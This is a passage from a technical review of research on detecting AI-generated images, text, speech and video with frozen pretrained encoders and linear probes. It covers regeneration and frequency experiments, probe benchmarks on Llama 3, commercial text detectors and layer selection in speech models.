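| Pretraining data | GenImage, accuracy | Chameleon, photographs labelled real | Chameleon, fakes flagged |
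|---|---|---|---|
| Web images | 96.5% | 93.3% | 89.5% |
| Satellite images | 70.6% | 94.8% | 12.1% |

Like other GenImage averages, the satellite version's 70.6% overstates how well it transfers. A detector that recognised only the training generator and its two close relatives, and guessed on the other five, would average about 69%. CNNDetection behaved almost exactly like this in the same test and also scored 70.6%.

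Zhou and colleagues conclude that DINOv3's ability to detect fakes depends entirely on exposure to generated images in pretraining. The experiment does not support such a strong conclusion, because the satellite data lack ordinary photographs of faces, rooms, animals and streets as well as AI-made images. An encoder trained only on satellite data may represent all such pictures poorly, whether they are real or fake. The satellite dataset is also less than a third the size of the web dataset. Elsewhere in the paper, the team says it does not claim to have proved a cause, because retraining such large models under controlled conditions would cost too much.

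Fake satellite images partly test whether unfamiliar subjects explain the satellite-trained encoder's failure on Chameleon, since the encoder knows this subject matter. In *GDD*, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) introduced a dataset of real and AI-made overhead images and found that web-trained DINOv3 still did better than the satellite-trained version. They attribute this to the web-trained model's more diverse training data. Unfamiliar subjects therefore can't fully explain the failure on Chameleon. But the web data are also larger and more varied, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI images in the training data either.

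The same dataset provides some evidence against the exposure explanation. AI-made satellite images are presumably rare on the web, yet a linear probe on the large web-trained DINOv3 flagged 72% of the ones made by generators that were not in the probe's training data.

### Regenerating a photograph

Cozzolino and colleagues looked for the statistical difference directly. They had a diffusion model regenerate real photographs, increasing the model's contribution while keeping the content the same.

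Their method uses DDIM, a way of running a diffusion model without random choices. The same starting noise always gives the same image, so the steps can also run approximately in reverse, from a photograph towards noise. This is called DDIM inversion. Each step is

x_τ = √(1 − β_τ) · (x_t − √β_t · ε) / √(1 − β_t) + √β_τ · ε

Here x_t is the image at step t, β_t is the noise strength at that step, and ε is the network's estimate of the noise in x_t. The fraction subtracts this noise to estimate the clean image. The rest of the formula mixes the same noise back in at the strength for step τ. The image becomes cleaner if τ is smaller than t and noisier if τ is larger.

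The experiment used 1,000 COCO photographs and two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. For each photograph, the team did the following:

1. They compressed the photograph with the generator's autoencoder, the component that converts between pixels and the smaller representation in which Stable Diffusion works.
2. They ran DDIM inversion to a chosen depth k, between 0 and the full depth T.
3. They removed the noise again with ordinary DDIM steps, using the photograph's caption as the prompt, and decoded the result into pixels.
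4. They gave the regenerated picture to a DINOv3 detector trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images.

At small depths, the result is nearly identical to the photograph. At full depth, it usually keeps the general subject and style but looks visibly different. Two standard measures of similarity to the original stayed almost constant up to about half the full depth. The detector's average score rose much earlier and passed the threshold of 0.5 while the pictures still looked the same. In the paper's example, the score was already high at less than 4% of the full depth.

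Malformed hands, impossible shadows and unusual subjects can't explain this rise, because the regenerated picture shows the same scene as the photograph. The team also points out that the detector's training images included no regenerated photographs, so it can't have learned to recognise this procedure. But it was trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is closely related to version 2.1. The experiment therefore shows what the detector responds to in images from these models, but not whether all other generators leave the same traces.

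The experiment also doesn't rule out exposure, since DINOv3's web data may have contained enough diffusion images for it to learn to represent these traces. The experiment shows that diffusion models leave a detectable difference unrelated to content, which the statistical explanation requires, but it doesn't show how the encoder came to capture that difference.

### Coarse and fine structure

An image can be split into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness and colour, and high frequencies are edges, texture and grain. Many older detectors look for traces of AI generation at high frequencies, which resizing and compression tend to remove.

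To find out which frequencies matter to frozen features, Cozzolino and colleagues combined each photograph with its regenerated copy. They used only copies made with Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 40% of full depth that the detector had labelled fake. Some combined images had the photograph's low frequencies and the copy's high frequencies, and others had the reverse. The team then varied the cutoff between low and high.

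The scores mostly followed the low frequencies. With low frequencies from the copy and high frequencies from the photograph, the score rose quickly as the cutoff increased and levelled off at 0.25. In the reverse combination, replacing only the copy's lowest frequencies (0 to 0.05) with the photograph's shifted the decision from "fake" to "real". DINOv3, its LoRA version and MetaCLIP 2 all behaved this way. This fits the detector's stability under resizing and JPEG compression, which mainly damage high frequencies.

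Huang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by removing frequencies from images made by ten commercial generators. With the cutoff at 0.5, frozen DINOv3 was 16.2 points more accurate on images that kept only the low frequencies than on images that kept only the high ones. On its own, this is weaker evidence than the experiment with combined images, because an image without low frequencies looks like a faint line drawing, and DINOv3 may represent such unusual pictures badly. The combined images avoid this problem because both of their sources look almost the same.

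The team also altered and rearranged squares of the images. Replacing half of the squares with their average colour lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, but shuffling squares within local neighbourhoods lowered it by 5.6 points on average and by 11.1 for images from the generator HiDream. Removing high frequencies and also shuffling squares across the whole image reduced accuracy almost to chance. So the signal is spread across the picture and depends on how its parts fit together.

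Huang and colleagues suggest that DINOv3 detects inconsistent perspective, lighting and layout. These are unlikely to be the main explanation, because the detector's score rose in the regeneration experiment while all three stayed essentially the same. Subtler differences in how brightness and colour vary across the image fit both sets of results better.

### Effective dimension

Cozzolino and colleagues then asked how regenerated images differ from photographs as a group. They measured effective dimension, which describes how many independent directions the variation in a set of data really uses. If λ_j is the variance along direction j and p_j is its share of the total variance, then

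ED = exp(−Σ p_j ln p_j), where p_j = λ_j / Σ λ_i

Suppose the data vary equally in four directions, so each direction's share of the variance, p_j, is 0.25. The sum −Σ p_j ln p_j is then 4 × 0.347, or 1.386, and ED = exp(1.386) = 4. If one direction instead has 0.85 of the variance and the other three have 0.05 each, the sum is 0.138 + 3 × 0.150, or about 0.59, and ED is about 1.8.

The team calculated this for blocks of the compressed images that Stable Diffusion works on. Each position has four numbers, so a 4-by-4 block is a point in a 64-dimensional space. For each block size and inversion depth, they collected the blocks from all the images and computed the variance in every direction.

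Effective dimension fell as the depth increased, reaching its minimum at about 75% of full depth. It then rose somewhat but stayed below the level of the original photographs. Average variance also fell. Regenerated pictures therefore vary less than photographs, and more of their variation lies in a few directions. The next section describes reports of a similar pattern in machine-written text.

This loss of variation is a plausible source of the signal, but the team did not show that the detector uses it. They measured variation in Stable Diffusion's compressed images, while the detector works with DINOv3's features. Effective dimension is also a property of a whole collection, so it doesn't explain how a detector can classify a single picture. To test whether the detector relies on the missing variation, researchers could restore it in the regenerated pictures and check whether the detector's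 score falls.

### Photographs passed through an autoencoder

Frozen-feature detectors rarely flag photographs that have only passed through a generator's autoencoder. Zhou and colleagues tested this on DDA-COCO, which contains photographs compressed and decoded by three versions of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. The DINOv3 probe flagged between 0.4% and 7.9% of them, about as often as it wrongly flags ordinary photographs. Perception Encoder flagged at most 17%. DDA, a detector trained on autoencoder copies, flagged 68% to nearly 100%. Cozzolino and colleagues found a similarly small effect with Stable Diffusion 1.4's autoencoder, which lowered the share of photographs that their detector labelled real from 97.9% to 95.5%.

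The results on low and high frequencies explain why. An autoencoder preserves the broad structure of a photograph and mainly alters fine detail. When Stable Diffusion generates a picture, the denoising network determines the broad structure, and the autoencoder only turns the result into pixels. In the regeneration experiment, the autoencoder acts alone at depth zero. The score starts to rise only when the denoising network is also used, so the main signal comes from denoising.

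This also helps explain why the probe works on PixelDiT, which has no autoencoder, and on Scale-RAE, which uses a very different kind. A detector that relied on traces of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder would probably miss both.

Whether the low detection rate is a fault depends on what the detector is used for. A photograph that has passed through an autoencoder still shows a real scene, so a fact-checker may want the detector to label it real. Someone checking whether a file has been processed by AI software would need a different detector.

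Encoders capture autoencoder traces, mainly in their intermediate layers. *Déjà VAE* (2026) describes a detector trained only on photographs and autoencoder copies of them. On unprocessed GenImage images, it matched a detector trained on 162,000 generated images. Most of its advantage over an earlier detector of this type came from using intermediate layers instead of the last one. On Chameleon, whose images have been edited and shared online, it did far worse than every detector trained with generated images. This would be expected if it relies on fine traces that processing removes.

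### Photographic style and camera traces

The regeneration experiments cover two related diffusion models and a few recent encoders. Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026), in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, studied the original CLIP and found that its features also respond to style. They paired photographs from an image-compression contest with AI images made from descriptions of them, and fitted a linear probe to the frozen features. They then used CLIP's text features to rate every image on 168 photographic attributes, such as sharp versus blurry detail.

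Among images of the same class, those with higher "fake" scores tended to have clean framing (correlation 0.33), clean rendering of low light (0.31) and high clarity (0.26). Those with lower scores tended to have the texture of instant film, a documentary look or legible text. A classifier given only the 168 ratings reached an AUC of 83.4%, compared with 92.1% for the full probe. A polished look therefore carries much of the information that separates the two classes, but these correlations do not prove that the probe uses it.

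Such a rule can fail badly on other generators. On a test set of mostly older GAN images, the same probe had an AUC of 9.4%, so it nearly always gave photographs higher "fake" scores than fakes. One likely reason is that low-resolution GAN images look less polished than photographs. A second probe, trained on GAN images, had an attribute profile almost uncorrelated with the first probe's (0.008). Willi and colleagues conclude that different training sets lead to different decision rules, rather than revealing one common signature of AI images.

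By contrast, Ojha and colleagues found that detection with CLIP transferred between GANs and diffusion models in both directions. Their training sets were roughly 90 to 100 times as large as the first probe's and used different photographs, which may explain part of the disagreement. CLIP's features probably encode several differences between photographs and AI images, and the training set determines which of them the probe relies on.

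Some of these differences may come from cameras and image processing. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) argue that encoders learn to detect traces of both because these traces correlate with subject matter. For example, football photos tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land. To test this, the team trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of ImageNet in which they had linked each type of object to a particular JPEG setting, more consistently in some versions than in others. The more consistent the link, the better the network's features predicted not only JPEG settings but also resizing, camera make and aperture.

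The researchers then used these networks to detect AI-made images with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The network trained on ordinary ImageNet averaged 57.3% accuracy, and those trained with strong links between objects and JPEG settings did noticeably better. This is the only experiment here that changes pretraining in a controlled way, and the change improved detection without adding any AI images. However, the test images come from the collection that Ojha and colleagues used, in which many photographs are JPEGs and many fakes are not. A network more sensitive to JPEG compression would do better on them even if it had learned nothing about image generation.

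Sensitivity to camera traces also doesn't easily explain DINOv3's success. Stojnić and colleagues found that self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2 are less sensitive to these traces than image-text models, although they did not test DINOv3.

### Evidence from older encoders and newer generators

The probe on the 7B model detects PixelDiT and Scale-RAE images almost perfectly, even though these generators came out three and five months after DINOv3. This rules out the simplest version of the exposure explanation, in which the encoder recognises the output of particular generators from its training data. Exposure could still explain the result if DINOv3 learned from older diffusion images what such images have in common, because PixelDiT and Scale-RAE are diffusion models too.

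The original CLIP is a better test of the weaker version. Diffusion images were still rare on the web when OpenAI released it, so its training data included hardly any, though it may have included GAN images. The probe that Ojha and colleagues trained on ProGAN images still detected most images from a latent diffusion model released after CLIP. Some generalization is therefore possible with little or no exposure to that type of generator. It was only partial, since CLIP scored 60.2% on Chameleon.

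Newer encoders do much better, and exposure could be part of the reason. Size also matters, since the 7B DINOv3 model did much better in the ten-generator test than the base model from the same family, which was trained on the same web dataset.

Ojha and colleagues also compared encoders by pretraining data. They tested two encoders from CLIP and two trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Each pair consisted of a vision transformer and one of the ResNet-50 networks mentioned earlier. They trained a probe on each encoder's features, using the same ProGAN images for all four. Both CLIP encoders did better than both ImageNet encoders, and the CLIP transformer did best. In plots of the features, real and fake images separated most clearly for the CLIP transformer and did not separate properly for either ImageNet encoder. The team suggests that CLIP did better because its 400 million pictures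 cover far more of the visual world, and because matching pictures with captions requires more detailed features than naming the main object.

This result fits both explanations. ImageNet's photographs predate modern image generators, so the ImageNet encoders were not trained on AI images, but their features are also less rich. The statistical explanation needs a definition of "rich" that doesn't depend on the result. Otherwise, its supporters could explain any encoder's failure, including that of the satellite version of DINOv3, by saying its features were not rich enough.

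The training method matters as well as the size and breadth of the data, because it affects which statistical differences an encoder captures. Giakoumoglou and colleagues attached the same kind of classifier to several types of encoder and found that DINOv3 transferred best. It did better than encoders trained with captions and those trained to reconstruct images or predict missing features. The most successful group of encoders learned by matching different views of the same picture.

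Detection is also possible without training on any AI images. *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) describes an encoder that learns from photographs by predicting the camera settings stored with them. A statistical model of the resulting features then flags any image that is unlikely to be a photograph. Because this encoder was built for detection, we can't infer from it why general-purpose encoders work.

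The statistical difference seems to be necessary for detection, and exposure to AI images in training seems to help some encoders use it. The regeneration experiments show that the difference exists. Probes on CLIP, and probably on SigLIP 2, can use it even though the encoder saw few or no diffusion images in training. The evidence that exposure helps is strongest for image-text models trained on recent captions, which have learned to link AI images with the right words. It is unknown how much exposure helps DINOv3.

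### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To measure the effect of exposure, researchers would have to train the same encoder several times, changing only the number of AI images in its training data. One copy could train only on photographs published before image generators became common. For the other copies, the researchers would replace, say, 0.1%, 1% and 5% of those photographs with AI images of the same subjects, saved in the same format and at the same size. They would then fit identical probes to all the copies and test them on images from a type of generator absent from every training set.

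If detection depends on having AI images in the training data, the copy trained only on photographs should miss most fakes, and the detection rate should rise with the share of AI images. If the statistical difference between photographs and AI images is enough for detection, all the copies should do about equally well. Unlike the satellite comparison, this design trains every copy on plenty of ordinary photographs.

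The researchers could also train one copy of the model on photographs and GAN images, then test it on diffusion images. This would show whether exposure to one type of generator helps with detecting another. For an image-text encoder, they could keep the AI images but delete words such as "AI generated" from the captions, to separate the effect of the pictures from that of the words.

The encoder would not need billions of parameters, because the base DINOv3 model, far smaller than the 7B version, already detects images from unseen generators well enough for an effect to show. Stojnić and colleagues have run controlled pretraining on an even smaller scale, using sets of 6.4 million captioned images that differed only in how strongly camera settings correlated with subject matter.

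## Tests on text, speech and video

The experiments so far concern still images. If frozen features work because generated content differs statistically from human-made content, the method should also work on media with different encoders and generators. Text is a demanding test because a detector cannot use camera noise, image size or JPEG compression as a shortcut, although human and machine texts in a benchmark can still differ in subject or length.

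### How a language model can encode text it did not write

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token from the tokens before it. Running a passage through the model gives a probability for each token in it, whether a person, the same model or another model wrote the passage. It also gives hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes at each token on the way to those probabilities.

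Many detectors use only the probabilities and need no labelled examples. The simplest calculates the average loss of a passage with tokens x_1 to x_n:

loss(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

Language models tend to choose likely tokens, so a low loss suggests machine text. If every token had a probability of 0.25, the loss would be 1.39. The perplexity, which is exp(loss), would be 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. But loss also depends on topic and genre. A standard legal clause can have a low loss even when a lawyer wrote it, and a chatbot's answer to a bizarre request can have a high one.

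Two well-known detectors described in Quaremba and colleagues' comparison use more refined measures. Binoculars runs two language models and divides the passage's perplexity by its cross-perplexity, a measure of how unlikely one model's predictions are under the other. This corrects for passages in which any continuation would be hard to predict. Fast-DetectGPT uses the fact that machine text tends to lie near a local peak of the model's probability, so changing some of its words usually makes it less likely. An earlier version, DetectGPT, altered the passage many times and scored every copy. Fast-DetectGPT approximates the result by sampling alternative tokens from the model's predictions, which takes much less computation.

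Some detectors use only a language model's estimate of how predictable the words are. A probe uses the hidden states of a model, called the encoder, and learns from labelled examples which of their thousands of numbers separate human from machine text. The encoder need not be related to the model that generated the text, so Llama 3 can be used to detect GPT-4's writing. The developer needs access to the encoder's hidden states, which rules out models available only through a company's interface.

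### Linear probes on Llama 3

In August 2026 Quaremba and colleagues compared linear probes with 16 other detectors. As described earlier, they take Llama 3 8B's state at the last token and compress it to 100 numbers at each layer. Their main version fits a separate probe to each layer. If h_k is the compressed state at layer k and v_k is that probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1, the passage's score is the average over all K layers:

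score(x) = (1/K) Σ h_k · v_k

A second version joins the numbers from all layers into one list and fits a single probe to it. It did about as well as the layer-averaged version on familiar material but usually worse on new material, so the results below are for the layer-averaged one.

The team used four benchmarks, each with four subsets that differ in one respect. DetectRL varies the type of writing (scientific papers, Reddit posts, Yelp reviews and news). MultiSocial has social-media posts in English, German, Russian and Chinese, and RAID has text from four families of generator. TSM-Bench covers four Wikipedia editing tasks, such as extending a paragraph or changing its style. Each subset supplied 1,500 training passages and 500 test passages, half of them human-written. The team measured transfer by training a detector on one subset and testing it on another from the same benchmark.

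The table shows the AUC averaged over the four subsets of each benchmark. RoBERTa is a small language model with all its weights fine-tuned for detection. TextFluoroscopy fits a nonlinear classifier to one middle layer of the same Llama model.

| Detector | DetectRL | MultiSocial | RAID | TSM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, same subset | 100.0 | 93.9 | 98.8 | 94.7 |
| Linear probe, new subset | 97.4 | 89.5 | 97.0 | 89.2 |
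| RoBERTa, new subset | 85.3 | 76.4 | 94.7 | 78.8 |
| TextFluoroscopy, new subset | 86.8 | 84.7 | 91.0 | 48.1 |
| Binoculars, no training | 92.9 | 75.3 | 92.4 | 55.8 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, no training | 76.7 | 69.5 | 80.8 | 51.1 |

Across the 16 transfer settings, the probe beat the strongest of four trained detectors by 0.4 to 11.9 points of AUC, with an average of 5.7. The paper's headline gain of 11 points on new material is therefore close to the top of the range. The lead was about 10 points on TSM-Bench but only 2.4 on RAID, the benchmark that most resembles the cross-generator tests on images. The probe also beat Binoculars in 15 of the 16 settings. The weakness of token probabilities is clearest on TSM-Bench, where both detectors that rely on them scored near chance.

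TextFluoroscopy uses the same frozen encoder, yet its performance collapsed on TSM-Bench, so a frozen encoder evidently does not ensure good detection if the classifier on top overfits. Quaremba and colleagues trained small neural networks of different depths on a middle layer, and each increase in depth lowered performance on both familiar and new subsets. They conclude that the boundary between human and machine text is mostly linear. The larger networks may also have done worse because 1,500 training passages were too few.

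The probe came close to its best performance with 10 to 100 training passages, and its results varied less between random samples than RoBERTa's did. The team had fitted the compression step on the full training set, which could have inflated the small-sample results, but repeating the test without compression gave the same pattern. On scientific text, the AUC rose with passage length, from 85% at 25 characters to 97% at 125 and 99% at 200.

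#### Whether the probes find one shared direction

A probe's weights define a direction in feature space, so the team could compare the directions of probes trained on different data. At layer 16, the directions were very similar within each benchmark and moderately similar across benchmarks. This partly supports the idea of a shared difference between human and machine text, but the high similarity within a benchmark may also reflect how its compilers collected the human texts and prompted the generators. Each transfer test stayed within one benchmark, so the results do not show how a probe trained on RAID would do on Wikipedia edits. Quaremba and colleagues say they have not established a universal direction.

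They suggest that the classes separate easily because machine text is less varied. They measured the hidden states of each class in four ways:

- Entropy describes how widely the information is spread.
- Effective rank counts independent directions, much like effective dimension in the image experiments.
- Anisotropy is the share of the variance that lies in the single strongest direction.
- Intrinsic dimension estimates how many numbers one would need to describe the states locally.

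Across most middle and later layers, machine text had lower entropy, effective rank and intrinsic dimension than human text, and higher anisotropy. The pattern held across several kinds of writing, though it was weaker in datasets that mix generators or include deliberate attacks. As with images, these are properties of a collection of passages, and the team did not test whether the probe relies on them to classify a single passage.

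The score along this direction also rose with the extent of AI editing in human-written passages, although the probe was trained only on the labels "human" and "machine". In a small test with 200 passages, two thresholds on this score sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 84.8% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for RoBERTa.

The main comparisons report only AUC, so anyone who wants to use such a probe cannot tell its false positive rate at a working threshold. Much of the benchmark text also comes from 2023 and 2024 models such as GPT-4. The other text studies below use generators as recent as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, so none of this evidence covers the far stronger models of late 2026.

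### Rewritten text and commercial detectors

People often paraphrase or polish machine text before they use it, and "humanizer" tools do this to avoid detection. On the paraphrased part of DetectRL, Quaremba and colleagues' probe had an AUC of 99.99%, against 90.7% for Binoculars and 78.6% for Fast-DetectGPT. But the probe had trained on passages with the same kind of paraphrasing, as had RoBERTa, which scored 99.9%. The test is therefore little evidence of how well a detector would handle a rewriting tool whose output it hadn't trained on.

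Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM-Generated Text Detection through Matched Conditional-Response Probing*, start from the idea that machine text often expands a short instruction, and that this relation may survive a change of wording. Their detector keeps Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini frozen and works as follows:

1. The model writes a short title for the passage.
2. It processes the passage twice, once with the title in the prompt and once without.
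3. The detector records how much the title lowers the loss of each token, how strongly the model's attention links the passage to the title, and how well the passage predicts the title.
4. A random forest, which is a vote among 100 decision trees, classifies the passage from summaries of these measurements.

The method shares features with both probing and probability scoring, since most of its measurements are losses and a trained classifier combines them. On rewritten, polished and expanded texts from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, its AUC averaged 96.2%, compared with 68.2% for Binoculars and 64.6% for Fast-DetectGPT. Replacing the title with random words or with another passage's title made the detector less accurate, so the detector uses the match between title and passage.

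The random forest outperforms Binoculars partly because it was trained on revised texts of the same kinds, while Binoculars had no training. Detectors do worse on material unlike their training data. A detector trained on Chinese legal text had an average F1 of 78.5% on Russian, Arabic, Urdu and Bulgarian, compared with 95.7% for detectors trained on each of those languages.

Commercial detectors may be the strongest competitors to frozen features on text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested Pangram, OriginalityAI, GPTZero and an open RoBERTa detector. Their corpus has 1,992 passages in six genres, from news to résumés, and the machine texts come from GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

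Pangram produced almost no false positives or false negatives on medium and long passages. It was the only detector to keep its false positive rate at or below 0.5% without missing much machine text. It also did well on passages under 50 words and still caught most machine text after the humanizer StealthGPT altered it. OriginalityAI and GPTZero were unreliable on very short passages and vulnerable to humanizers, and the RoBERTa detector was unsuitable for serious use.

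Error rates in use could be higher than the near-zero rates on this corpus. Even if all 1,992 passages had been human-written and none had been wrongly flagged, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. Still, the study reports error rates at specific thresholds on text from several newer models, which the main probe comparisons do not.

Less is known about how Pangram's commercial detector works than about how well it performs. The company has released a model called EditLens, which estimates how much AI has edited a text. According to Quaremba and colleagues, the version they tested as a detector is RoBERTa-Large with fine-tuned weights. This suggests that Pangram fine-tunes its models instead of probing frozen ones, but the commercial product may be built differently. EditLens did badly in their comparison, with an AUC between 31% and 75%, so its results can't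 be used to judge the commercial detector's accuracy. Neither study compared Pangram's product with a linear probe on the same passages, so there is no basis yet for saying that frozen features are the best way to detect machine text.

### Speech

The main speech encoders learn by predicting hidden parts of recordings. During training, wav2vec 2.0 hides stretches of speech and learns to pick the correct content for each gap from several candidates. XLS-R applies the same method to about 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages. WavLM also predicts hidden content, but from recordings with added noise or overlapping speakers. The large versions of all three have 24 transformer layers, and each layer outputs 1,024 numbers for every 20 milliseconds of sound.

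Most of the speech results below are equal error rates, where chance is 50%. An equal error rate is measured at the threshold where the detector misclassifies the same share of fake and genuine recordings. Finding that threshold requires the test set's labels, so the rate shows how well the detector's scores separate fake from genuine recordings, but not how well the detector would do with a threshold chosen in advance.

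In *A SUPERB-Style Benchmark of Self-Supervised Speech Models for Audio Deepfake Detection*, Ali, Adupa and colleagues (2026) compared 20 frozen encoders under identical conditions. For each encoder, they trained a small neural classifier on a weighted sum of its layers, averaged over time. All the training data came from ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of clean studio-style recordings and synthetic speech. The table gives equal error rates in percent. In-the-Wild and Deepfake-Eval-2024 contain deepfakes that circulated online. The last row uses simple frequency measurements instead of a pretrained encoder.

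| Encoder | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2021 DF | ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild | Famous Figures | Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | 2.0 | 4.3 | 14.4 | 20.1 | 29.6 | 45.4 |
| UniSpeech-SAT | 2.0 | 7.4 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 46.6 | 49.8 |
| WavLM Large | 2.3 | 11.5 | 17.5 | 24.3 | 35.4 | 49.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 7.7 | 11.6 | 20.0 | 40.5 | 44.4 | 55.8 |
| No pretrained encoder | 42.8 | 44.8 | 49.8 | 48.4 | 48.4 | 47.1 |

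Error rates rise sharply on unfamiliar recordings. XLS-R's error rate is ten times as high on In-the-Wild as on ASVspoof 2019, and it is close to chance on Deepfake-Eval-2024, where no encoder got below 40%. Three very different encoders have exactly the same error rate on that collection, 49.800%, which may mean that their classifiers gave most recordings nearly the same score.

Comparing XLS-R with wav2vec 2.0 Large shows that the choice of pretraining data matters. The two models have the same basic design, similar sizes and the same training method, but wav2vec 2.0 Large was pretrained on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks. On In-the-Wild, the error rate of XLS-R is half that of wav2vec 2.0 Large. Ali and colleagues list parliamentary debates, audiobooks, volunteers' recordings and telephone calls as the pretraining data for XLS-R, so it probably included very little synthetic speech.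 Exposure to fakes is therefore hard to credit for the lower error rate, which supports broad pretraining on genuine material. ASVspoof 5 is a less reliable test of this explanation because its source recordings may overlap with the pretraining data of XLS-R and WavLM.

#### Choosing layers

The classifier trained on the frozen features accounts for much of the error. In *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, Beheshti, Rostami and Chen (2026) used frozen XLS-R and trained only on ASVspoof 2019, as Ali and colleagues did, but their equal error rate on In-the-Wild was 4.9%, compared with 20.1%. They used four layers (6, 7, 17 and 19) and a classifier that learns which moments of a recording to weight most. They also trimmed silences and added reverberation and noise during training. An earlier detector by Xiao and Vu,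 which uses all 25 layers of the same encoder, had an error rate of 6.9%.

To choose the layers, the team fitted decision-tree classifiers to each layer separately and ranked the layers by balanced accuracy on six test sets. Five of those sets also went into the final average, so that average is somewhat optimistic. The choice still appears fairly stable. Layers 6 and 19 stayed in the top four whichever test set the team left out, and swapping in neighbouring layers made little difference.

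A detector using one poorly chosen set of layers had an error rate of 0.39% on held-out ASVspoof 2019 recordings and 25.3% on other collections. A developer who tests only on recordings like the training data would miss this problem, just as one who tests only on held-out images from the training generators would miss the damage from fine-tuning.

Serrano, Duroselle and colleagues (2025) studied six frozen encoders layer by layer in *Improving Out-of-Domain Audio Deepfake Detection via Layer Selection and Fusion*, with training data from ASVspoof 5. For every encoder, error rates fell sharply towards the middle layers and rose again near the output. With XLS-R, a classifier that used only layer 6 had an error rate of 5.6% on In-the-Wild, compared with 9.8% for one that could use all layers. On average over four collections, however, the classifier with all layers did better, with 9.4% against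 10.6%. The researchers chose the best single layer by its test results, which favours the single layer in these comparisons.

How well each encoder performed depended heavily on the collection it was tested on. BEATs, which was trained on general sound rather than speech alone, had the lowest error rate of the six encoders on multilingual synthetic speech (4.1%), but its error rate on In-the-Wild was 42%. Adding the scores of four encoders reduced the average error to 7.7%.

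Beheshti and colleagues say they used decision trees because logistic regression, a linear method, had near-chance accuracy on unfamiliar collections. This seems to conflict with the success of linear probes on images and text, and with that of Serrano and colleagues' single-layer classifier, which is also linear as they describe it. Different training data could explain the conflict. So could a misplaced threshold, because Beheshti and colleagues measured accuracy, which depends on a preset threshold, whereas Serrano and colleagues reported equal error rates, which do not.

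#### False alarms and fine-tuned rivals

In a 2026 contest, the entry described in *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* applied logistic regression to features from four frozen encoders. It caught every fake that other teams had submitted, but it also flagged 11.25% of the organisers' held-out genuine recordings. The team set its cut-off by ranking all the test files, which is impossible when recordings have to be judged one at a time.

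In *When Normality Shifts*, Niekurzak, Kozuch and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid dependence on known fakes by training a detector only on genuine speech. They calculated the average and spread of genuine speech features at four layers of frozen WavLM, then scored each recording by its distance from that distribution. On ASVspoof 2019, the detector's equal error rate was 8.5%, close to the 7.9% of a classifier trained on real and fake speech with the same frozen encoder. At a 1% false positive rate, however, the detector caught only 69% of fakes, while the classifier caught 79%. On the 2021 DF collection, which has new generators and compressed audio, the detector's equal error rate rose to 22.1% and the classifier's to 14.9%. The genuine speech had changed as well as the fakes. Resetting the threshold on unlabelled recordings did not help, because the detector's scores had become less reliable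 at ranking fakes above genuine speech.

Fine-tuned detectors also fail on unfamiliar speech. In *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026) fine-tuned XLS-R to detect fakes in recordings that mix speech with background sounds. The detector's equal error rate was between 4% and 5% on fake speech from two sources in its training data, but 36.7% on speech from a podcast generator it had not been trained on.

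Direct comparisons do not clearly show whether freezing the encoder is better than fine-tuning it. Beheshti and colleagues' frozen detector had lower error rates than a similar encoder fine-tuned with LoRA on most unfamiliar collections, but a higher one on ASVspoof 2019 (3.2% against 0.5%). A detector by Tran and colleagues that fine-tunes all of XLS-R was slightly better than the frozen detector on In-the-Wild and had less than half the frozen detector's error rate on ASVspoof 2021 DF. It has 318 million trained parameters, while the frozen detector has 1.34 million.

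### Video

The simplest way to apply an image detector to video is to score individual frames and average the scores. Zhou and colleagues report that with this method, linear probes trained on images, such as the one on DINOv3, clearly outperform detectors built for video on two video benchmarks, VidProM and GenVideo. They attribute this to the encoders' resistance to blur and compression, which are common in video.

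*Video as Natural Augmentation* (2026) describes a detector built on the large DINOv3 model. Averaging up to eight frames per video at test time, instead of using one, barely changed the results, and mean accuracy peaked at 90.6% with two frames. This may be because the frames of a clip mostly repeat the same evidence. The method also ignores anything wrong with the motion.

*Rethinking the Readout* (Cui, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses frozen features to look for such errors. Its encoder, VideoMAE, was trained on videos of human actions and outputs features for every patch of every frame. A fully fine-tuned VideoMAE with its standard output reached an average AUC of 88.3% on the benchmark AIGVDBench, below the 90.0% of the 2023 method based on frozen CLIP, even though CLIP is an image encoder.

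The team traced the problem to averaging. If z_t is a patch's features in frame t, the change to the next frame is

v_t = z_(t+1) − z_t

Averaging the patches before comparing frames gives the same result as averaging each patch's change between frames, so opposite changes cancel. If one number goes up by 1 in one patch and down by 1 in another, the average change is 0. The new detector instead averages the absolute values of the changes, |v_t|, which gives 1 in this example. It also weights patches by their content and how much they change, then passes both results to a small trained network that processes consecutive frames. The added parts have about 0.5 million trained parameters.

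With the encoder frozen, this raised the average AUC over 20 test sets to 95.3%, compared with 93.1% for DeMamba, the best specialised video detector. The training fakes came from three generators that also appear in the test, but excluding every test set with one of their names lowers the average only to 95.0%. The detector's weakest result was 87.7% on Wan 2.1, where DeMamba and DDA, an image detector, both did better.

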